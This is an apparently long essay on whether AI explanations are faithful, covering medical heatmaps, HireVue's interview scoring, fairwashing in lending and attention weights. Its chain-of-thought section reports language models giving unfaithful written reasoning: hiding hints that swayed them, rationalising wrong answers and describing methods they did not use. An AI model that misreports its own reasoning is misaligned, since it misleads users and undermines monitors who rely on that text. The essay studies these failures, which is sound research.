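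Other experiments also suggest that heatmaps add little to a good prediction. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when the heatmap was added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and amounts to seven more correct readings out of 875 if every surgeon read every scan at each stage.

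The order of the stages may have affected this result. The surgeons had already judged each scan twice before they saw a heatmap, and may have been reluctant to change their minds. But practice alone could have improved their accuracy at the last stage.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the AI's advice in this experiment was always correct. Anything that makes people follow correct advice more often will improve their accuracy, even an empty explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could be different with incorrect advice, and *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

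Researchers could separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence by giving some clinicians false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small experiment of this kind. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the scores in the explanations that accompanied an insulin dose, without telling the doctors. If the content of an explanation is useful, doctors should make better decisions with the original than with a shuffled version.

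### Should hospitals validate the model instead?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They are responding to the argument that explanations would win health workers' trust and make AI decisions transparent. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous internal and external validation of the model itself. External validation means testing the model on patients from somewhere other than the source of its training data. They also advise against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

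Their proposal would address some of the worries that lead people to ask for explanations. For example, someone who suspects that a model does badly on patients over 80 can measure its accuracy on them. In Jabbour's experiment, this could have exposed the age-related bias before any clinician saw a prediction, whereas the explanations did not prevent the harm.

A group led by Boris Babic made a related criticism in *Science*. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the group thinks post hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

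Cinà and colleagues reply that there is no need to choose between validation and explanation. They agree that an explanation cannot replace a clinical trial, and say that thorough evaluation should happen by default. But trials are slow and expensive, and may not reflect the patients doctors see in practice. An explanation could help developers discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

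They also reject the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, they point out, because some knowledge of how it works helps to control its failures. This is a fair reply to the claim that understanding is never necessary, but it does not show that a heatmap provides the relevant kind of understanding. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment do not seem to have gained it.

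A second objection is that validation can miss important faults. Researchers who found shortcuts in models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays warn, in Health Exec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses*, that external tests alone may not reveal a flawed model. The same shortcut can exist in both the training data and the external test data. If two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a model that relies on posture will appear to work at both but may fail at a third with different practices.

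This is a good reason not to rely on a single external test. It supports researchers using explanations to look for faults across many X-rays, which is different from showing a heatmap to a doctor who has to decide about one patient. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can be useful to researchers in this way and objects only to using them for decisions about individual patients. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

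They still disagree about individual patients when the data are not images. Cinà and colleagues argue that health records are different because each entry has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a doctor may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense. This is more plausible than the same claim about pixels, but in Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example, a doctor who checked the explanation this way might have rejected a perfect model.

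The European Union has not entirely followed Ghassemi's advice against requiring explainability. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that its AI Act classifies AI in medical products for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They ask whether developers are now building explanations to meet doctors' needs or to satisfy documentation requirements.

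Direct validation is also rare. A review cited by Fotopoulos and colleagues found that, of 717 radiology AI devices authorised for sale by the US Food and Drug Administration, 33 had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients instead of using stored scans. These figures do not show that explanations replaced the missing tests, because manufacturers might have skipped the tests even without explanations to offer. But for most of these devices, a doctor who distrusted the heatmap would have had no prospective test to consult.

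## Explanations offered for hiring, lending and other decisions about people

Some large companies have job applicants answer questions on camera with no interviewer present, and a program then scores their answers. HireVue, a Utah company with more than 1,100 customers, sells such a system and in 2022 published an "explainability statement" about how the scoring works. The statement is a useful test of whether explanations lend credibility to a method, because an employer could easily take an account of how the scores arise as evidence that they pick out better workers.

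### The end of facial analysis

HireVue used to analyse applicants' facial expressions as well as their words. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the complaint accused HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices and of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. EPIC also called the results "biased, unprovable, and not replicable", according to the National Law Review.

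These were unproven accusations, and MIT Technology Review (2019) wrote that it was unclear whether they would lead to anything. It added that bias in hiring tools is very difficult to prove because most companies won't release their data or explain their algorithms. For the same reason, outsiders would have struggled to confirm that the tools worked.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that the company had stopped using it in March 2020, after internal research found that language analysis had improved and that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value". EPIC (2021) notes that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry. The company did not concede that facial analysis had never worked. Because the research was internal, applicants could not check the company's claim that better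 language analysis had made the facial data redundant.

The explainability statement came two years later, so HireVue did not use it to defend facial analysis.

### What HireVue explains

HireVue (2022) called the statement an industry first at its launch. The company also said that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had reviewed the statement, but such a review is different from testing the scores that the statement describes.

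One stated purpose of HireVue's explainability statement is to help employers meet their duties under data protection law. In *Hirevue's AI Explainability Statement, An HR industry first*, the company's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2022), adds that explaining how the technology works helps to correct false assumptions. HireVue also uses the statement in sales. In a guide for corporate buyers, it says that buyers increasingly require structured documentation before they approve an AI tool, and it recommends the statement to those who want full technical depth.

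HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes three steps for scoring an applicant's answer. A program transcribes the answer, a language model converts the text into 768 numbers, and a regression formula turns those numbers into a score for a competency such as adaptability or teamwork. The system does not use the applicant's face or tone of voice.

HireVue trained the system to predict human ratings. Two or three people scored each recorded answer on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", using a guide with examples of behaviour at different levels.

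HireVue applicants can receive a feedback report explaining their scores if the employer allows it. The company writes that explaining a score is "essentially a task of describing the Competency being measured" and the level the applicant reached. Such a description tells applicants what their score means but not why they got it.

The company also runs a version of the erasure test, deleting sentences and phrases from answers and checking how the score changes. For example, it found that the phrase "handle change very easily" was important to the adaptability score. This is real evidence about the model, because the same system that scores applicants also scores the altered answers.

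HireVue concludes that its models are "well-aligned" with the raters' guide. Its statement contains no figures for this comparison. The comparison also tests mainly whether the explanations are plausible, and an applicant who says she handles change very easily may not do so at work.

The competencies may also be less separate than a feedback report suggests. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024) examined 15 HireVue scores and found an average correlation of 0.58 between scores for different competencies. The communication score correlated more closely with the other scores (0.74) than with human ratings of communication. Liff and colleagues think the shared method of measurement probably explains much of this. A report that discusses an applicant's composure and problem solving under separate headings may therefore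 describe much the same quality of her answers twice.

### Do the scores predict job performance?

The main figure in the 2025 statement is a correlation of 0.69 between HireVue's scores and the human ratings, from a study of 99,411 answers. HireVue says it evaluates its models on answers that were not used to train them.

This is a respectable result, because the raters did not fully agree with one another. For the earlier set of scores, Liff and colleagues estimated the reliability of the averaged human ratings at 0.66. By a standard formula, even a perfect measure of what the raters were trying to judge would correlate with their ratings at only about √0.66, or 0.81. The earlier scores correlated with the ratings at 0.66.

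HireVue calls its raters experts, but Liff and colleagues describe the thirty people who rated answers for their study as having limited experience of rating interviews. These raters received an introductory training session of up to two hours, a session of up to an hour and a half on each competency, and further coaching where necessary.

An employer presumably cares more about how well applicants would do the job than about what these raters would have thought. The 2025 statement gives no figure on job performance. It says employers can later compare interview data with the performance of the people they hired, but it reports no such comparison.

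The statement does describe tests of fairness. One is the "four-fifths rule", under which a group's pass rate is a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. This check is worthwhile and looks directly at results instead of relying on an explanation, but an employer who picked applicants at random would usually pass it too. HireVue also quotes favourable conclusions from audits it commissioned, but these concern fairness and professional standards and again include no figure for job performance.

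Liff and colleagues provide better evidence outside the statement. They compared HireVue's scores with measures of performance at five organisations and found an average correlation of 0.24. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, this correlation means that someone in the top half of scores has about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half of performers, compared with 50 per cent for someone picked at random.

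The true relationship may be stronger. If employers had mostly hired people with high scores, the range of scores among employees would be narrow, which tends to lower the correlation. Liff and colleagues did not correct for this because they knew too little about how the employers had used the scores.

However, four of the five authors worked at HireVue, and they did not preregister their analysis plan. They offer anonymised performance data on request, but not the interviews. HireVue's 2025 statement cites their article as a benchmark for its correlation with human ratings, without mentioning the 0.24.

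In a white paper, Leutner, Liff and colleagues (2021), in *HireVue's Assessment Science*, reported correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 with "job-related outcomes":

| Role | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Safety behaviour | 0.34 |
| Call centre reservation sales | Sales performance | 0.25 |
| Retail sales associates | Staying for a year | 0.29 |
| Technology sales representatives | Sales performance | 0.42 |
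| Flight attendants | Hiring outcomes | 0.49 |
| Tutors | Clients' ratings | 0.35 |

The highest correlation is with hiring outcomes, which show who got the job, not how well they did it. If the recruiters saw the scores before deciding, some of that correlation may reflect their trust in the scores. Leutner and colleagues also say that HireVue can build a custom model to predict one outcome for one customer, so some of these results may not apply to its standard scores.

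The evidence therefore suggests that HireVue's scores have some value, though most of that evidence comes from HireVue itself. An employer can compare 0.24 with how well its own recruiters predict performance, since it would still have to choose among applicants without the scores.

HireVue is a weaker example of the credit reading than it might first appear, because the company did measure job performance. But a buyer who read only the explainability statement would learn how closely the scores imitate human raters, not how well they predict job performance. These documents don't show whether any employer confused the two measures.

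HireVue stresses that the employer always makes the final decision. But a diagram in its *Explainability Statement*, in an edition with a 2022 copyright notice, shows recruiters advancing applicants in the top tier and watching interviews from the lowest tier only if they have too few candidates. Some applicants could therefore be passed over because of a score, without anyone watching their answers. Under the 2025 statement, applicants can opt out of automatic scoring and have recruiters rate their answers instead.

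### Fairwashing

HireVue measures the pass rates of different groups. A company that offered an explanation instead of these figures could more easily hide discrimination, a practice known as *fairwashing*. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank tells a rejected applicant that its model would have approved her loan if she had twice her income, which may be true, but omits that the model would also have approved it if she had belonged to the favoured group.

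Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to produce misleading explanations automatically. They left the unfair model unchanged and searched for an explanation that made it look fairer, whereas Slack and colleagues disguised a biased model so that LIME and SHAP would miss the bias.

The account is a *rule list*, a short series of instructions such as "if debt payments exceed 35 per cent of income, refuse; otherwise, if the applicant has a steady job, accept". Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that usually agree with the unfair model but treat the groups more equally. It can produce a rule list for the whole model or for a single decision. Aïvodji and colleagues report that this was feasible in experiments on real datasets.

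A fair rule list can agree closely with an unfair model. Suppose Maria's bank receives 900 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and its model accepts 540 people from A (60 per cent) and 40 from B (40 per cent). A rule list that matches every decision about A, but accepts the same 40 people from B and 20 more, accepts 60 per cent of both groups. It disagrees with the model about only 20 of the 1,000 applicants, so the bank could truthfully say that its explanation matched 98 per cent of the model's decisions.

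In general, to hide a gap in acceptance rates between two groups, a rule list must disagree with the model on a share of applicants at least as large as

(the smaller group's share of applicants) × (the gap in acceptance rates).

Here that is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. If the groups were the same size, it would be 10 per cent. The smaller the minority, the more easily a high rate of agreement can hide discrimination against it. These figures are lower limits, and whether a short, innocent-looking list can come close to them depends on the data.

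In all 20 disagreements in this example, the model refused someone from group B whom the rule list would have accepted. A regulator with the bank's actual decisions could find the discrimination by comparing the groups' acceptance rates, without any explanation of the model, but would probably miss it with only the rule list and the 98 per cent figure.

The experiment by Aïvodji and colleagues shows that fairwashing is possible, but not how common it is or whether any lender has done it. It also shows that a high rate of agreement with a model does not establish that an explanation is accurate about the decisions that matter most.

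### Is explainability a "bait and switch"?

Boris Babic and the law professor Glenn Cohen have described explainability as a "bait and switch". They argue that people ask for the actual reasons behind a decision but get an after-the-fact rationalisation from a second, simpler model fitted to the outputs of the model that made the decision. A fairwashed rule list is an extreme example, because the bank never used it to make decisions. Babic and Cohen therefore think lawmakers should be wary of requiring such explanations. They would prefer an open choice between an interpretable model and an opaque one that may be more accurate.

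The best reply is that some explanations don't involve a second model. HireVue's deletion test uses the system that scores applicants, and Maria's bank would use its own model if it ran her application again with lower debt payments. She would then know how that one change affects the model's result, though not how other changes would.

I think this reply refutes the claim that every post hoc explanation replaces one model with another, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered.

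Some explanation methods, such as LIME, fit a second model. Even if an explanation correctly identifies what would have changed a decision, it does not show that the decision was well founded.

### What the law requires

In US lending law, an explanation must be more than plausible. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If Maria's bank were American and its model had relied mainly on her recent move, giving "existing debt" as the reason would break this rule, even if it looked sensible.

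In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular that applied the rule to complex algorithms. It said that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation's accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it would remain even if the circular were withdrawn.

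In a 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice also emphasised what a company had really done. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might help to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which a company can find out by running the model again. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

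Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, although a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. A company might try to comply with a general description that was accurate but told the applicant little.

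New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies more on measurement. According to HireVue's guide for buyers, a covered employer must have a current bias audit, publish the results, give candidates ten days' notice and offer an alternative assessment on request. None of the listed duties requires the employer to explain an individual score or show that the scores predict job performance.

The duties to explain have a similar gap, because an explanation can be true without justifying the decision. An American lender that refused an applicant mainly because she had recently moved house could satisfy its duty to give reasons by telling her so, even if moving house had no bearing on whether people repay their loans.

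## Attention weights and written reasoning in language models

A language model produces text by predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time. Attention weights are numbers the model computes for the words it reads, and *chain of thought* is the text it writes before it gives its answer. Researchers value both mainly because they make models perform better, but many have also read them as explanations of the model's output.

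### What an attention weight does

Suppose a network has to decide whether a film review is positive, and the whole review is "The film was dull". The network gives each word a weight α. The weights are positive and add up to 1. It also has a score s for each word, and it calculates the probability that the review is positive as

σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + α₃s₃ + α₄s₄),

where σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −4 gives about 0.02.

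Here are invented numbers for two networks that use the same weights:

| Word | Weight | Score if the network reads each word alone | Score if it reads each word in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0 | −3.8 |
| film | 0.10 | 0 | −4.0 |
| was | 0.05 | 0 | −4.1 |
| dull | 0.80 | −5 | −4.0 |

Both networks get a total of −4.0 and classify the review as almost certainly negative. "Dull" looks like the reason because it has by far the largest weight.

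Swapping the weights of "was" and "dull" raises the first network's total to −0.25 and its probability to 0.44. The second network's total is then −4.1, so its probability stays at about 0.02. Its score for "was" already reflects the word "dull", so the swap has little effect.

### Very different weights, nearly the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that real networks often behave like the second one. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and were common at the time. Given a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", one of their networks gave a large weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible but left the prediction almost unchanged. The new weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the output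 was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

They got similar results on many other texts, including news articles and hospital records. They also compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients, and the change in output after deleting the word. On the classification tasks, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients was mostly between 0.35 and 0.47, and on one set of newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.81, as we would expect from the first network in our example.

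However, when a network predicted diabetes from a patient's records, changing the attention weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such records are enough to identify the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not a perfect standard and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace had obtained the alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and inserted new weights directly, searching for them separately for each text. The average film review in their data had 179 words, which gave them 179 weights to adjust and only one output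 to preserve. Their success is therefore not surprising, and it does not show that any trained network would produce such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different weights. For each text, the training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in weights),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights different. This worked, though the resulting weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one such network was as accurate as the original, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 on a scale that ends at about 0.69.

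Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. On two sets of news texts, a network that gave every word the same weight did almost as well as one that learned its weights. They dropped these datasets because weights that a network doesn't need cannot explain much.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simple network that looked at each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 out of 1 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights also did clearly better on two of the other three datasets, and about equally well on the third. They conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the relationship between words and labels.

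I think this is right, but it does not establish whether the weights are faithful. The test shows that the original weights pick out words that help predict the correct label. The network that produced the weights may still have relied on other words, or on information about "dull" that had been mixed into its numbers for "was".

The two pairs of researchers also meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of why the network made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers want only a plausible account, which a second explanation would not discredit. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their own results should worry anyone who looks to attention for the "one true, faithful interpretation". So the titles exaggerate the disagreement. Neither paper supports presenting a heatmap of attention weights as the reason for a prediction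 without further tests.

### Attention weights since then

Later work showed that the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train networks with alternative weights for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method that had worked for classifying texts did not produce different weights on these tasks. This may be because a network has less freedom when it must find a particular answer in a text than when it only chooses between "positive" and "negative".

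*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises researchers to be extremely careful about drawing conclusions from attention patterns. It adds that the weights can still help diagnose a fault if a model focuses on the wrong part of its input.

The 2019 debate concerned small recurrent networks with one layer of attention. Current language models have dozens of layers, each with several sets of weights, so a single heatmap describes even less of the computation. Researchers still measure attention, but some now treat it as one clue among several. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), for example, investigates why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. The share of attention on the words "Do not" was 0.006 both when the model followed the instruction and when it failed, so less attention to those words does not explain the failures. The paper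 describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, which shows where information could flow but not whether the model used it.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many people now look to a model's written reasoning for an explanation instead. A model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm may write that 25 + 144 = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. Such a chain of thought often improves the answer because it breaks the problem into easier parts. It also looks like a record of how the model solved the problem.

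A user can also ask for an explanation after the model has answered. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this only produces more output. The model runs again and predicts text that fits the request. If it has no information about the calculations behind its first answer, it can describe them only by luck. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

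He cites two New York lawyers who submitted a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it replied that it was. This is a clear instance of the credit reading, in which a model's account of its output makes people trust output that is wrong. But the reply was a false statement about the world, so it would have misled the lawyers whether or not it matched anything inside the model.

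Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internal calculations. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

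Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation together makes no fundamental difference. But a chain of thought has the advantage that the model produces it before the answer, so it can affect the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether it does, and whether it includes everything else that affected the answer.

### Hints that the text leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that a chain of thought can leave out an important influence on the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers rearranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the question they had to answer, even when it was wrong. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and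 never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks.

Other researchers have since used a more direct test, in which they ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint presumably influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions this.

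Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a revised version of their paper, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training a model to reason seems to help, but DeepSeek-R1's rate differed by about 20 percentage points between the two studies, so these numbers depend heavily on the hints and on what counts as mentioning one.

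Both reasoning models are now more than a year old. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer ones and found higher rates of faithful reasoning, but the rates depended on the method of counting. One automatic classifier rated 69.7 per cent of the reasoning faithful, and another rated 82.6 per cent faithful. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two classifiers differed by 43 percentage points.

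The same paper found that a model can mention a hint in its chain of thought but leave it out of its answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Someone who read only the final answer and the reasons in it would not have learned about the hint.

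### Does a missing hint make the text unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object to the hint test. They argue that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still help produce the answer. For example, the hint "the answer is C" might lead a model to write an argument for C, which then leads it to choose C. Zaman and Srivastava measured such indirect effects and found that hints can influence an answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions them. They argue that a missing hint therefore does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

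*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers definitions that help here. Imagine that Maria's bank gives her loan application to a language model, which writes that her debts are too high and then refuses her. Its text is

- *sufficient* if knowing the text makes it easier to predict the refusal
- *complete* if, once we know the text, the application itself tells us little more about whether the model will refuse her
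- *necessary* if changing the text would change the decision.

A text can have one of these properties without the others. If Maria's recent move led the model to refuse her, and it then wrote about her debts because that sounded better, the text might be sufficient but not necessary. If the move instead led the model to write about her debts, and that text led to the refusal, the text would be necessary but would still omit an important cause, the move.

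The hint test measures whether the written reasoning is complete, so Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing it does not show that the text had no effect on the answer. But Maria wants to know what led to the refusal, and she cannot learn that from a text that leaves out her move, even if the text contributed to the decision.

Some chains of thought not only omit steps but misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". It wrote several steps of working that led to 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the result match.

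### When the answer depends on the text

A common reply to these findings is that a chain of thought is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A model may have memorized that the square root of 144 is 12, in which case deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" will not change its answer. Barez and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the model did not rely on the step, although, as with other erasure tests, it could have used both the step and its memory. With a long calculation, the model may not have a memorized answer to fall back on.

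Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea by planting mistakes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its chain of thought, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the text matters, the mistake should often lead to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small language model, this happened more often on harder sets of questions:

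| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Planted mistake led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison is not quite fair, because the mistakes in the mathematics questions were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore also tried misleading statements on the mathematics questions, and these caused wrong answers only 6.5 per cent of the time. Wrong numbers in difficult arithmetic problems caused wrong answers 64.5 per cent of the time. The difficulty of the task seems to matter much more than the type of mistake. Jia and Mu found the same pattern in a second model, and a weaker version of it in a third model trained on a reasoning model's output.

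These results support the reply, but two problems weaken that support. On a hard question, a model's answer may be less certain and easier to change, so a planted mistake could alter it even if the model had not needed its original reasoning. Conversely, a model may correct the mistake, in which case its answer stays the same even though it clearly used the text. Jia and Mu tried to count such corrections separately, but the number depended heavily on the instructions they gave to the language model they used as a classifier.

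They also say that they tested only whether the text affects the answer. A chain of thought could pass this test and still leave out a hint.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied commonsense and analytical questions, where a chain of thought often improves accuracy very little. They found that when reasoning models changed their initial answer, they were more likely to be correcting a mistake. Chains of thought that left out a hint still sometimes affected a model's confidence in its answer, so on these tasks a text can be both influential and unfaithful.

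*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by keeping only cases where the answer changes with the text, but warns that the model may still use reasoning that it does not write down.

In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist makes a broader defence, arguing that the experiments do not justify ignoring what a model writes and that reading it has striking advantages over other ways of interpreting models. This is reasonable, since a chain of thought is in plain language and can describe intermediate steps, which a heatmap or a list of SHAP scores cannot. But those methods are easy to improve on, and doing so does not make the text a complete account of what the model did.

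### How many papers rely on it

Barez and colleagues estimated how often researchers treat chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. They used the language model GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mentioned the technique in their abstracts. In the 2025 version of the study, 244 of these papers (24.4 per cent) both described chain of thought as interpretable and used it as a main feature of their own model or dataset.

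To check the classifier, the researchers read 100 of the papers themselves and agreed with it on 83. It found a claim where they saw none in only 5 per cent of cases. However, their question to GPT-4o began by saying that chain of thought is not interpretable, which may have affected its answers.

For the 2026 version, they classified papers from the same period again, using five levels that range from no claim at all to relying on the text for safety. They counted only papers whose main claims would fail if the text did not reflect the model's actual reasoning. There were 217 of these, or 21.7 per cent. The total changed little, but the share among papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, fell from 63 per cent (17 of 27) to 38 per cent (14 of 37). The share among medical papers went from 38 per cent (16 of 42) to 40 per cent (14 of 35). With so few papers in each field, these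 percentages are only a rough guide.

I would not read the 21.7 per cent as the share of papers that pass off a chain of thought as the reason for a decision, because the 2026 count includes papers that use the text only to diagnose a model's errors. The count also doesn't measure how many of the texts were unfaithful. Still, roughly one in five of these papers depends on the text being faithful, and experiments since 2023 have repeatedly failed to find reliable faithfulness.

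### Checking an argument and citing a reason

Developers also monitor chains of thought for signs of trouble. An incomplete chain of thought can be enough for this, because a suspicious passage only has to prompt a closer look. Citing it as the reason for an answer requires a more complete account of how the model produced that answer.

A reader can sometimes check a model's written argument without knowing whether it describes how the model reached its answer. The calculation for the triangle shows that the perimeter is 30 cm, even if the model had memorised the answer. Barez and colleagues mention a similar view about medicine. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data and then justify it from textbook knowledge, and the justification could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They reply that relying on such justifications may lead to too much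 trust and hide biases in how the model really decides. Both points seem right to me. Which matters more depends on whether the doctor can check the argument against the patient's test results or can only judge whether it sounds sensible.

The 2026 version also distinguishes between kinds of failure. It calls a text that rationalises a hint "actively misleading". It is less critical of a text in which the model miscalculates the triangle's third side as 16 cm and later uses the correct 13 cm without comment, since the answer is right and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency. A text that omits a memorised shortcut is incomplete but not necessarily false, so it may also be useful if someone validates it.

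If the model's written reasoning compared Maria's debt payments with the bank's limit, a loan officer could check both figures. The officer would have little to check if the model wrote only that her finances looked stretched. The bank could instead remove her recent move from the input and rerun the model several times, since its output can vary, to see whether the written reasoning had left out something that mattered.

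## Sparse autoencoders and the random baselines that nearly match them

A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer, so some researchers look inside the model instead. A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network trained to break a model's internal numbers down into concepts people can name. To test how much these autoencoders learn, researchers have trained them on language models with random parameters, or fixed some of the autoencoders' own parameters at random values. On several common measures, these versions scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on trained language models.

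### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single number may be high for several unrelated concepts, so examining the numbers one by one reveals little.

A popular explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept, or *feature*, has its own direction f_j, a fixed pattern across the whole list. The activations x for a word are then a weighted sum of these directions,

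x = Σ_j a_j f_j,

where most of the weights a_j are zero because only a few concepts are relevant to any one word.

Suppose a tiny model has to store three concepts from Maria's loan application in just two numbers. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for debt, (−0.5, 0.87) for moving house and (−0.5, −0.87) for income. Activations of (2, 0) would mean "debt" with a strength of 2.

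The autoencoder has to discover such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder computes a list of values z, known as *latents*, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activations:

z = ReLU(W x + b) and x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j + c.

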